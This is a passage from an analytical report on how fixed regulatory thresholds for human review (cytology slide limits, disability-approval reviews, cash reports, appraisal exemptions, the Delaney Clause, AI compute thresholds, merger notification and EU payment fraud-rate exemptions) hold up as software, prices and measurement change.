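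By 2016 the government had better data on how long the work takes. Gutierrez describes a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study that timed 102 screeners. The median time for a full manual review was close to the 4.8 minutes that the limit of 100 implies, so the experts' guess was reasonable. But the median time doesn't show how many abnormalities people miss at that speed.

Gutierrez proposed replacing the fixed weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with individual ones. The imaging system would start every screener at the median times from the study and update the weights every few weeks based on that person's performance. If the system measured only speed, a screener who rushed would get lower weights and therefore a higher limit. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a set range, which would cap how far rushing could raise the limit. The FDA didn't adopt individual weights for the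 next device it authorised.

### Digital slides and AI

That device was Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which the FDA authorised in 2024. It photographs the whole slide, and an AI program selects images of suspicious cells and arranges them in a gallery. The screener must look at the entire gallery, and goes back to the glass slide if still uncertain. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* counts each gallery review as half a slide, so a screener may again read 200 cases a day. Hologic's user instructions, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), repeat that a supervisor should set lower individual limits where necessary.

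In the trial that supported the authorisation, teams from four laboratories reviewed 1,994 slides. They identified 81.5% of the slides with high-grade lesions or cancer when they used the AI gallery, compared with 74.0% when they used a microscope alone. They also gave slightly more false alarms with the gallery.

Hologic compared the speed and accuracy of 12 screeners in this trial, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and found almost no relationship between the two. This is weaker support for a limit of 200 than it appears, because it compares different people. A naturally fast screener may be as accurate as a slow one, even if both would become less accurate when asked to screen 50% more cases. The 2010 experiments tested the effect of asking screeners to work faster, but the Hologic trial did not. The trial also used far more abnormal slides than routine screening,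 between 31% and 39% of the total, so the screeners had little reason to expect a negative result.

Results from routine use are more encouraging. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 500,000 cases at a large laboratory in Dallas that adopted the Genius system in August 2024. The average number of cases per screener per day rose from 74.5 to 94.7, and the share of abnormal results rose from about 4.9% to 6.4%. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, screeners who read more slides found proportionally fewer abnormalities.

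The study can't show how much of the increase was real disease. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (2025), Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues had staff at the same laboratory read 1,500 slides with both systems. Screeners took 65 seconds per case with Genius and 133 with ThinPrep, and the teams called 10.0% of cases abnormal with Genius and 6.3% with ThinPrep. They agreed with the laboratory's original negative results less often when they used Genius (92.0%) than when they used ThinPrep (96.1%), so some of the extra findings may be false alarms. But the original results came from the laboratory's ordinary ThinPrep workflow, which gives the older system an advantage in this comparison. Hologic employees co-wrote both studies.

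The Dallas laboratory also illustrates how a fixed 10% recheck takes up a larger share of the work as the first reading gets faster. Its four more experienced screeners did all the rechecks, by microscope, and their daily caseloads rose by only 5% to 17% after the change, while those of four other screeners roughly doubled. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that the rechecks are one reason for the difference. Under the official count, reading 100 negative slides by microscope uses 100 slides of allowance and rechecking ten uses another 10, so rechecks take up 9% of the total. With the AI gallery, the first reading uses only 50, so ten manual rechecks take up 17%.

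Regulators have had to decide how another old rule applies to digital images. The 1993 regulations require staff to examine slides on the premises of a certified laboratory. Since 23 March 2026, federal policy has required anyone who reads digital slides elsewhere to have a separate certificate for that location. The American Society for Clinical Pathology has asked the government to reconsider the policy (ASCP, 2026). CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows* (2026) reports similar objections from pathologists who say years of practice have shown that remote reading is safe.

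New York, which has stricter limits than the federal government, may relax them. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes to raise the general daily limit for cervical slides from 80 to 100 and delete an exception that lets a laboratory director approve up to 96 for a screener with documented accuracy. The state would keep the six-monthly assessments and the 10% recheck. The proposal was open for comment until 4 September 2026, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards*.

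### Social Security's review of half of all approvals

State agencies decide whether people who apply for federal disability benefits meet the medical criteria. The Social Security Act requires the federal government to review at least 50% of these agencies' approvals for disability insurance, which workers earn through their contributions. This check, called a *pre-effectuation review*, happens before any payment. In 2005 Congress extended the requirement to adults who qualify for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for people with low incomes. The minimum for SSI has also been 50% since fiscal year 2008.

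People make the initial decisions, and the law fixes how many of their approvals federal staff must review, but the Social Security Administration uses software to help choose which ones. Its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2025) explains that a predictive model draws a random sample from the decisions most likely to be wrong.

The table uses the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for 2024 and the equivalent reports for 2023 and 2019.

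| Fiscal year | Approvals | Reviewed | Share reviewed | Returned to the state | Changed to a denial | Saved per $1 spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 709,472 | 363,637 | 51.3% | 4.4% | 2.0% | $15 |
| 2023 | 626,056 | 317,921 | 50.8% | 4.3% | 1.7% | $12 |
| 2024 | 691,173 | 354,496 | 51.3% | 4.1% | 1.6% | $12 |

The percentages for returned and changed cases are shares of the cases reviewed. The agency reviewed just over the legal minimum share in all three years, so its workload followed the number of approvals. It did about 36,600 more reviews in 2024 than in 2023, although reviewers changed a slightly smaller share of decisions.

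The fall from 2.0% to 1.6% could mean that state examiners became more accurate, that the model became worse at finding their mistakes, or that federal reviewers missed more of them. These percentages also do not measure the accuracy of all approvals, because the agency deliberately reviews the riskier ones. The 2024 report nevertheless gives 98.3% as the share of *all* favourable disability insurance decisions in which reviewers found no deficiency. That figure matches the share of *reviewed* decisions that did not change.

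### Is it worth reviewing the fiftieth-percentile case?

In 2024 the reviews cost $74 million, including appeals, and the agency expects them to save $919 million in lifetime benefits. That is about $12 saved for every $1 spent, which seems like a strong argument for reviewing at least half of all approvals.

But the $12 is an average over all the reviews. If the agency lists approvals by risk and reviews the riskiest first, the last case it needs to reach 50% is in the middle of the list. Whether that review is worthwhile depends on what it saves, not on what earlier reviews saved.

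Suppose the agency divides all approvals into ten equal groups by risk and reviews the top five, saving an average of $12.50 per $1 spent on review. If reviewing each group saves half as much as reviewing the one before, the first saves about $32 per $1 and the fifth about $2, so all five are worth reviewing. If each saves only a quarter as much as the one before, the first saves about $47 and the fifth about 18 cents. The average is still $12.50, but the agency loses money reviewing the fifth group. The annual reports don't break savings down by predicted risk, so readers can't tell from them which pattern is closer to the truth.

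Average savings show how far a case's savings would have to fall before reviewing it stopped paying for itself. Disability insurance reviews save an average of $14.00 per $1, so a case in the middle of the list breaks even if it saves one-fourteenth as much as the average case and costs the same to review. Cases at the 50% minimum may well save that much. SSI reviews save only $3.30 per $1, so a case in the middle of that list must save almost a third as much as the average. A good predictive model could easily push the middle of the SSI list below that level, because the better it is at putting errors at the top, the fewer are left in the middle.

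Because the law sets a separate 50% minimum for each programme, the agency can't cut SSI reviews and do more insurance reviews instead. Doing so might not save money anyway, because the extra insurance reviews would come from below the middle of that list, where the $14 average can't be relied on.

The agency believes that feedback from the reviews makes state examiners more careful, but these figures don't include any savings from that. They also leave out the delay for claimants. In 2024, nearly 349,000 of the reviewed approvals stood, and those people had to wait for a review before they could receive any money.

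The agency also expects only 55% of the approvals it reversed in 2024 to remain denials after all appeals. The other 45%, about 2,560 people, should eventually get their benefits. Some may have become sicker during the appeal, but many of the cases were probably close calls that competent people could decide differently.

### Reviewing only approvals

The 50% rule applies only to favourable decisions. The agency also reviews some denials, using a similar predictive model, but the law does not require it to review a set share. Deficiencies found in these reviews don't count against a state's accuracy record, although the state must correct them.

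If an examiner approves a borderline claim, there is about a 50% chance that a federal reviewer will check the file, and a higher chance if the model rates the case as risky. A denial is less likely to be sent back. This difference gives a cautious examiner a reason to deny the claim, even if no one intends it. The incentive is limited because a separate quality assurance programme measures the accuracy of state decisions, and the agency uses the results to judge whether each state performs acceptably. The annual reports contain no evidence on whether the reviews lead examiners to deny more borderline claims.

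Checking approvals more often than denials is defensible, since only people who are refused have a reason to appeal, and a wrong approval may cost the government hundreds of thousands of dollars over a lifetime. However, an appeal takes time and effort that some disabled people don't have. The reports value the reviews by the benefits the government avoids paying. On that measure, benefits awarded after a denial review would count as a cost, so denial reviews would look like a worse investment the more wrongly refused claimants they found.

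### What each number controlled

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves open | How it adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of negative slides | The minimum share that a second person sees | How many missed abnormalities the second person finds | The percentage stayed the same through three generations of devices |
| 100 slides a day | The counted workload of each screener | How long screeners look at each field and how often they examine the whole slide | The FDA changed how much each kind of review counts |
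| 50% of disability approvals | The minimum share that federal staff review | Which approvals they review, how thoroughly, and how many denials they check | Congress extended it to SSI, and the agency uses a model to choose cases |

The slide limit changed most in practice, although the number 100 stayed in the regulations. Once a slide could be given a weight of one half, laboratories could review slides from twice as many patients under the same limit. This let them benefit from new devices without waiting for new regulations, but it made the evidence for the weights as important as the evidence for the limit. Most of the evidence for the weights came from manufacturers, who can sell more devices if each slide counts for less.

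Social Security can find more errors with the same number of reviews by improving its model, without redefining anything or getting permission. The cervical rule allows much less of this because it requires random selection, apart from the high-risk patients that laboratories must include. But a laboratory can use the random part of the sample to make a rough estimate of how many abnormalities its screeners miss, while Social Security learns little from its targeted reviews about the half of approvals that nobody reviews.

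Social Security must report its results to Congress every year, so the public can see that the share of decisions changed on review has fallen since 2019. Laboratories must also compile annual statistics, including how many slides first read as negative were found to be abnormal when rechecked, but the cytology regulation doesn't require them to publish the results.

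## What has happened to fixed thresholds in other areas of regulation?

The American rules on cervical slides and disability awards fixed a percentage, but many other thresholds fix an amount, such as a sum of money, a trace of a chemical or a quantity of computing. Regulators have seen such amounts lose their meaning because prices rose, software became able to do work that the rule reserved for a person, instruments improved, and the quantity being measured stopped matching the concern behind the rule. Only the property valuation case involves a human check that software can replace. The others involve reports, bans and legal duties, so they show how a fixed amount can become outdated but provide little evidence about how well reviewers work.

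### The $10,000 cash report

Banks in the United States must file a currency transaction report on any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency, and investigators can search them for signs of drug dealing, fraud or terrorism. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation.

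*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculates that a threshold adjusted for inflation since 1972 would have reached about $72,880 in 2023. The threshold was still $10,000, so the rule had come to cover transactions about a seventh as large in real terms as those it was written for.

The number of reports rose by about 62% between the 2002 and 2023 fiscal years, and GAO thinks inflation may have contributed. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million reports in the ten years to 2023, an average of 16.7 million a year. If the threshold had been adjusted for inflation, they would have filed at least 90% fewer in every year since 2014, an average of under 1.7 million a year.

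Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of these reports filed in that period. This suggests that the government collects far more reports than it can use, but it doesn't show which ones it could do without. If investigators mostly open reports of $10,000 to $20,000, indexing the threshold would have removed useful reports along with unused ones. GAO therefore recommended that FinCEN analyse which kinds of report go unused before it raises the threshold or widens the exemptions. FinCEN agreed, and in 2025 it was still working on the analysis.

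Congress has considered a simpler solution. The House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the threshold to $30,000 and then adjust it for consumer prices every five years. The Senate version, the *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), has the same figure and interval, according to the Senate Banking Committee's summary (2025).

A threshold of $30,000 is about 41% of GAO's inflation-adjusted figure, so the bills would reverse only part of the erosion. They would also update the new threshold for inflation every five years, but if prices rise by 3% a year, it would still lose about 14% of its value before each update.

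Rounding could do more damage than the delay. The House bill rounds every updated amount to the nearest $500, which hardly matters for a $30,000 threshold but matters for the bill's $3,000 thresholds. With inflation of 1.5% a year, $3,000 becomes about $3,232 after five years, which rounds back down to $3,000. If the Treasury starts each calculation from the rounded figure, the threshold would never move at that inflation rate, despite being indexed. Calculating every update from the original amount and rounding only the result would avoid this.

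The $10,000 threshold was still in force in September 2026. A committee had sent the House bill to the full chamber in March, and the Senate bill had gone to the Banking Committee the previous October. In July the House passed a large package of other banking measures, which needed 60 votes in the Senate (Williams, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*, 2026). The package's contents list has no section on cash reports (House Rules Committee, *Text of H.R. 6955, the Main Street Capital Access Act*, 2026). The package would raise several of the size thresholds that determine which banks a regulation covers, and adjust them for inflation every five years (Congressional Research Service, *H.R. 6955*, 2026). Lawmakers sometimes attach financial measures to the annual defence bill, but the version the House passed in July contained none (America's Credit Unions, *House clears FY27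 NDAA, government funding through Dec. 4*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

The Treasury could raise the banks' threshold itself, because it set the number by regulation. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that Treasury leaders were discussing an increase (Roland (2026), *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department might also consider how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That would turn a rule based only on value into a form of targeted selection, in which a familiar shopkeeper could deposit $15,000 without the bank filing a report but a new customer could not. A week later, Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, reported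 plans for a separate Senate bill to index bank regulatory thresholds.

### Lower thresholds at the border, and splitting

While officials discussed raising the national reporting threshold, FinCEN cut it sharply in some places. A March 2025 order required money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges, in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200, according to Reg Report's *FinCEN order ramps up CTR filing by money services businesses* (2025). FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 after six months, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025).

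The area the order covers has also changed. In March 2026 it included parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), covers three counties in New Mexico and five in Texas from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. Court injunctions exempt some Texas businesses.

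FinCEN says the orders give investigators leads on Mexican drug cartels. Wimer (2025), writing for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that opposes the orders, objects that the affected businesses serve working people, many without bank accounts, who cash pay cheques or send money to their families. The two sides disagree partly about what the threshold is for. A $1,000 threshold captures a fortnight's wages as well as the unusual transactions that a $10,000 threshold picks out.

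Unlike the national threshold, each order expires by law after 180 days unless FinCEN renews it, so the agency has to decide at least twice a year whether to keep the number. But the filing software has not been updated to match. It may warn a business that its transaction is below $10,000, and FinCEN's orders instruct businesses to ignore that warning.

Any published threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. Someone with $27,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on each of three days and avoid a report, because the rules combine transactions made by or for the same person on the same day, but not over a week. Some of the banks and other filers that GAO interviewed found the one-day rule unclear, and some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people were no use to them.

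In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is lawful. The law helps against criminals but makes some innocent people look suspicious. A restaurant that takes $9,000 in cash every day has the same bank statement as someone hiding a larger sum. The tax authorities seized money from some small businesses on this basis, and in 2019 Congress barred them from doing so unless the money came from an illegal source or the owner had split it to hide another crime.

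When a reporting threshold is lowered, people can split their transactions into smaller amounts to stay below it. For the border businesses, the ordinary duty to report suspicious transactions can start as low as $2,000. A customer who splits $1,800 into two $900 payments on different days stays below both that threshold and the new one, so FinCEN can only encourage the business to report the evasion voluntarily.

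A supplier can likewise split a large invoice so that each part falls below the threshold for automated payment. Raising the threshold with inflation would only let the supplier charge a little more on each invoice. Randomly checking a small share of payments below the threshold would be a better deterrent, because a payment of any size could then be checked.

FinCEN has also dropped a plan to lower another threshold nationally. Banks must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more, and in 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed cutting this to $250 for cross-border transfers. They withdrew the proposal in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*.

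### Property valuations, when software can replace the appraiser

A bank that lends against a house needs to know what the house is worth, because it will have to sell it if the borrower stops paying. Inflated valuations contributed to the failure of hundreds of American savings institutions in the 1980s. In 1989 Congress responded with a law that required state-licensed or certified appraisers for many property loans and let banking regulators decide which loans were small enough to exempt.

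The regulators raised the threshold to $250,000 in 1994, then to $500,000 for commercial property in 2018 and $400,000 for homes in 2019. For smaller home loans, a bank needs a simpler evaluation, which someone without an appraiser's licence can prepare. That person may use an automated valuation model, a program that estimates a price from recent sales and the property's features, as long as the bank also considers the property's actual condition. Loans that government-backed agencies buy or insure follow those agencies' own rules.

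In 2019 the regulators justified the increase by citing the rise in house prices since 1994, the time and money that borrowers would save, and a shortage of appraisers in rural areas. They also said they had no evidence that the change would endanger banks. The threshold rose by less than prices did. Consumer price inflation alone would have taken $250,000 in 1994 to about $430,000 in 2019, and house prices had risen faster. Even so, the regulators estimated that the increase would exempt about 72% of the home loans that the rule covers from the appraisal requirement, up from 56%.

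Inflation can justify restoring a threshold to its old real value. It can't show whether that was the right value in the first place, or whether it is still right when a program can do much of the work. This depends on how much an appraiser adds. Suppose an appraisal costs $500 more than an evaluation. Evaluations badly overstate the property's value in 2.5% of loans, an appraiser would prevent half of these mistakes, and each mistake costs the bank 10% of the loan on average. Using the earlier break-even formula, an appraisal pays for itself on loans above

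$500 ÷ (0.025 × 0.5 × 0.10) = $400,000.

If better software then cuts the share of bad evaluations to 1%, the break-even loan rises to $1,000,000, even though prices haven't changed. If the software gets worse, the threshold should fall, even in a year of high inflation.

These numbers are invented, and the regulators would find the real ones hard to measure. A bank learns what a house was worth only when someone sells it, perhaps years later and in a different market. Appraisers are also an imperfect standard, because they seldom value a home below the price the buyer has agreed to pay. This could mean that most buyers pay a fair price or that most appraisers go along with the deal, and a low override rate is ambiguous in the same way.

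One appraiser's mistake affects a few loans, but a program that misjudges a housing boom could overvalue every house in a city. The bank would then take its losses all at once, when it could least afford them.

Since October 2025, federal rules have directly addressed the quality of the software. Six agencies wrote them under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. A mortgage lender that uses an automated model to value someone's main home must have policies to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect the data from manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with laws against discrimination. These duties apply whether the loan is above or below $400,000.

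The rules let each lender decide how accurate its program must be, and they don't link the appraisal threshold to the test results. A lender whose program is wrong by 15% on a typical house can therefore skip the appraiser on the same loans as a lender whose program is wrong by 5%. But the random testing would provide much of the evidence regulators would need to set the threshold by accuracy.

### The Delaney Clause and the meaning of zero

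A rule can also become stricter because measurement improves. In 1958 Congress required companies to show that new food additives were safe. Under a clause named after Representative James Delaney, no additive could count as safe if it was "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress passed similar clauses for colourings in 1960 and for animal drugs in 1962. The 1958 clause also covered some pesticides, because the law treated their residues as additives if they became more concentrated during food processing.

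The clause named no amount, so the threshold was effectively zero, which in practice meant the smallest quantity a laboratory could detect. In the 1950s chemists commonly measured residues in parts per million, and by the 1980s they could measure many in parts per billion or less. Suppose tomato paste contains 50 parts per billion of a cancer-causing pesticide. A laboratory that cannot detect less than one part per million finds nothing, and the paste is legal. A more sensitive laboratory finds the pesticide, and the same paste becomes illegal although it is no more dangerous than before.

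Toxicologists were also testing more chemicals on rodents, often at very high doses, and finding more that caused cancer. The law therefore covered more substances as well as smaller traces.

Regulators looked for ways to ignore trivial risks. The clause on animal drugs allowed a drug if approved tests found no residue in the meat, and the FDA could decide how sensitive the tests had to be. In 1987 it settled on tests sensitive enough to detect a residue that would give a person about a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, so "no residue" in practice meant no residue above that level of risk.

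The FDA tried something similar with colourings, where the law gave it less discretion. In 1986 it approved two dyes for cosmetics after estimating the lifetime cancer risks at one in 19 billion and one in 9 million. A federal appeals court overturned the decision the next year in *Public Citizen v. Young*. The judges accepted that the risks were tiny but found that Congress had made no exception for such risks.

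The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless decided in 1988, with some scientific support, to allow pesticide residues in processed food if the risk was negligible. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had pointed out in 1987 that the clause could make food less safe. The clause kept out new pesticides with a very small cancer risk, while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use because the EPA had approved them before anyone tested them properly. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a case about four pesticides, another appeals court ruled against the EPA. It held that the clause banned cancer-causing additives however small the risk, and that only Congress could change this.

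In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure. The EPA could now set a limit for each residue according to its danger, so a food no longer became illegal just because a more sensitive instrument detected a residue. The Delaney provisions still apply to other additives and to colourings. In January 2025, the FDA withdrew its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because it had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism that caused the cancer does not occur in people.

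It took 38 years to change the rule for pesticides, and at least one court had ruled nine years before the change that regulators could not soften such a clause themselves. A rule-maker who writes "any" or "none" instead of a number leaves the makers of measuring equipment to set the threshold, because it becomes the smallest amount their equipment can detect.

Rules on automated decisions can have the same problem. Suppose a caseworker must check every benefit claim where the declared income differs at all from official records. When the agency writes the rule, employers send records once a year and only large gaps show up. Later the agency starts receiving payroll data every month, and half of all claims show a mismatch of a few cents because of rounding or a late payday. Caseworkers now have far more claims to check but few contain a real error, and reviewers tend to miss errors when they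 are rare. The agency could avoid this by requiring a check only if the mismatch would change the award by more than a stated amount.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Laws on advanced AI give extra duties to developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, or could cause harm on a large scale, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26. A 2023 US executive order used the same figure for a reporting duty until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

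Legislators don't care about arithmetic for its own sake. They worry about what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, but this is difficult to test and developers can dispute the results. Computing power is much easier to establish. For the most common kind of language model, engineers estimate it as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. Doubling the parameters takes it to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above. The developer can work this out before training begins, so a regulator can have advance warning.

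The threshold weakens as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The AI Act came into force in August 2024. If the central estimate has held since then, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 operations in August 2024 by using about 9 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold.

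Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model use more computing on each question. Both can make a model more capable than one would expect from the amount of computing used to train it. The second is especially hard for these laws to handle, because they don't count computing done after training.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs have kept growing. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. If that rate continued until the end of 2026, leading models would use at least 25 times as much as in August 2024. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models, including many well behind the best.

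Whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose, which no formula can determine. If they want to catch every model above a certain level of danger, they should lower it as training becomes more efficient. If they want to cover only the few most advanced models, whose risks nobody yet knows, they should raise it as those models grow. On the estimates above, the 2024 figure would have to fall about elevenfold by the end of 2026 for the first purpose and rise at least 25-fold for the second, so leaving it unchanged serves neither.

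The European threshold is easier to change than the Californian one. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend it by a *delegated act*, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for amending it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if other evidence, such as its test results or number of users, suggests an equivalent risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk.

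California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in Senate Bill 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. But only the legislature can make them. (Whether an agency or a legislature should hold this power is a question for a later section.)

The European arrangement uses computing power as a first filter that officials can correct in either direction. Such a measure probably can't be relied on for more than that. An organisation that sends cases to human reviewers based on something easy to count, such as a document's length or the number of records a program consulted, should expect the same drift and will need a way to review risky cases that fall below its threshold.

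### What indexing can and cannot do

Some thresholds do keep up with the economy without much argument. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually wait 30 days while officials decide whether to investigate. This is a value rule for human review, although the officials review business deals rather than a program's output. Congress raised the main threshold to $50 million in 2000 and required the Commission to adjust it every year from 2005. It reached $133.9 million in 2026. Congress doesn't need to pass a new law for each adjustment, and companies know to expect one every January.

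The choice of index greatly affects how much a threshold rises. The merger threshold follows gross national product, which measures the total income of the country's residents, so it rises with the size of the economy as well as with prices. If Congress had chosen consumer prices, the figure for 2026 would be under $90 million. Congress now faces the same choice for banks. The bills on cash reports would use consumer prices, while the banking package that the House passed would tie a $10 billion threshold for reviewing bank mergers to the growth of the economy, according to the Office of Congressman Scott Fitzgerald. A price index suits a rule about what a sum of money can buy, while an index of the whole economy makes more sense for a rule about how large a company is compared with others.

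How often regulators update a threshold also matters. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted a rule in November 2025 that updates many of its thresholds every two years, or sooner if prices have risen by more than 8%. The two-year schedule limits routine work, and the 8% trigger protects against sudden inflation, unlike a fixed five-year interval.

Even a well-indexed threshold doesn't keep the workload steady. The American merger threshold followed its index as intended, but the agencies received 3,520 notifications in the 2021 fiscal year, up from 1,637 in 2020, because companies made many more deals.

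An index also carries forward any mistake in the original figure. When Congress raised the merger threshold in 2000, it exempted many smaller deals from review. The economist Thomas Wollmann later found that mergers between competitors became more common among the newly exempt deals, which suggests the notification requirement had been deterring some of them. Annual indexing has kept that exemption in place, whether or not Congress would have chosen it with this evidence.

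Above all, a price index contains no information about errors. The finance department in the earlier example checks every payment above $2,500 because, at an error rate of 1%, reviews break even at that amount. Suppose prices and wages rise by 30% while better software cuts the error rate to 0.1%. Indexing raises the threshold to $3,250, but the break-even payment is now $32,500. If worse software had instead doubled the error rate to 2%, the right threshold would be $1,625, and indexing would have moved it in the wrong direction. To get either case right, the department would have to link its threshold to the error rate, as the EU does with fraud rates for some card payments.

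## Can a threshold be tied to a measured error rate?

European payment law has had such a threshold since September 2019. A bank or other payment provider with little fraud may let customers make larger online payments without confirming them, but it loses this permission if its fraud rate stays too high. Software decides which payments need a person's confirmation, and a measured error rate limits how large a payment it can let through. That person is the customer rather than a reviewer, but much of the design could also apply to staff review.

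### The European rule for online payments

Someone who pays online in the EU must normally pass *strong customer authentication*, which requires two of three kinds of evidence of identity: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or something they are (such as a fingerprint). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment provider skip this check if the payment meets three conditions. The provider's software must score the payment as low-risk and find no warning signs, such as malware or unusual spending. The payment must fall within a band of up to €100, €250 or €500. And the provider's fraud rate must not exceed the *reference rate* for that band.

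| Payments up to | Reference rate, cards | Reference rate, credit transfers | Expected fraud on a card payment at both limits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 5 cents |

The last column multiplies the amount by the card rate. Under the earlier break-even formula for value rules, this product should stay constant if the cost of a check, the catch rate and the share of value lost don't change. It is nearly constant across the two lower bands, but the top band is about three times as strict as the lower two, so a provider must cut its fraud rate sixfold to double the amount it can exempt. Larger payments may attract more fraud than average, which would justify some of the extra strictness.

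### A provider whose fraud rate rises from 0.05% to 0.08%

The provider calculates its fraud rate over a rolling 90 days:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type.

Fraud counts in full even if the provider later recovers the money. Because the rate measures value, one fraud of €5,000 counts as much as 50 frauds of €100. The European Banking Authority (EBA) helps national regulators apply the rules consistently. Its *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* states that a provider has a single fraud rate for its remote card payments of all sizes, rather than one for each band, and compares it with each reference rate in turn.

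Auditors must check the provider's method, model and reported rates at least once a year. An external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that.

With a rate of 0.05%, the provider qualifies for the €250 band but not the €500 band. Suppose its rate then rises to 0.08% and is slow to fall.

| Quarter | Fraud rate | Largest exempt payment | What the provider must do |
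|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | €250 | Monitor its fraud rate |
| 2 | 0.08% | €250 | Tell the regulator immediately and describe its planned remedy |
| 3 | 0.08% | €250 | Stop exempting payments above €100 once the quarter's rate is known |
| 4 | 0.07% | €100 | Continue to authenticate larger payments |
| 5 | 0.06% | €100 | Send the regulator evidence of recovery before it resumes |
| 6 | 0.05% | €250 | Monitor its fraud rate |

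The provider keeps the €100 band throughout because its rate never exceeds 0.13%. It loses the higher band only after two consecutive quarters above that band's limit, but regains it after one quarter back within the limit.

The two-quarter delay prevents a brief burst of fraud from disrupting thousands of customers' purchases, but it also lets fraud above the limit accumulate. If the provider handles €1 billion of remote card payments a quarter, the 0.06% limit corresponds to €600,000 of fraud. At 0.08%, it has €800,000 a quarter, which adds up to €400,000 above the limit over two quarters before it has to stop. A provider that alternated between 0.08% and 0.05% would never have two quarters in a row above the limit, so it could keep the band indefinitely even though its average rate would be 0.065%.

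When a provider loses a band, its customers do the extra checks themselves, in a few seconds each, and shops bear part of the cost when people abandon a purchase. The provider doesn't need to hire anyone, but a benefits agency whose rule suddenly tripled the number of reviews would have to find more caseworkers to do them.

Losing a band also doesn't guarantee that customers will have to authenticate. A card payment involves two providers, the customer's bank and the shop's, and EBA's *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption* explains that only the one using the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate. If the customer's bank has lost the €250 band, the shop's bank can still request an exemption for a €180 purchase, although the customer's bank can refuse it.

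### How a compliant rate can hide risky exemptions

The fraud rate covers both the payments that customers authenticated and those that the provider exempted, so safe payments can keep the overall rate low despite losses on exempt ones. For example, the provider might process €1 billion in payments a quarter, including €200 million in exempt payments of between €100 and €250 each.

| | Exempt payments from €100 to €250 | All other payments | Pooled rate |
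|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the rise | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| After the rise | 0.24% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| After losing the band | None exempt | 0.04% | 0.04% |

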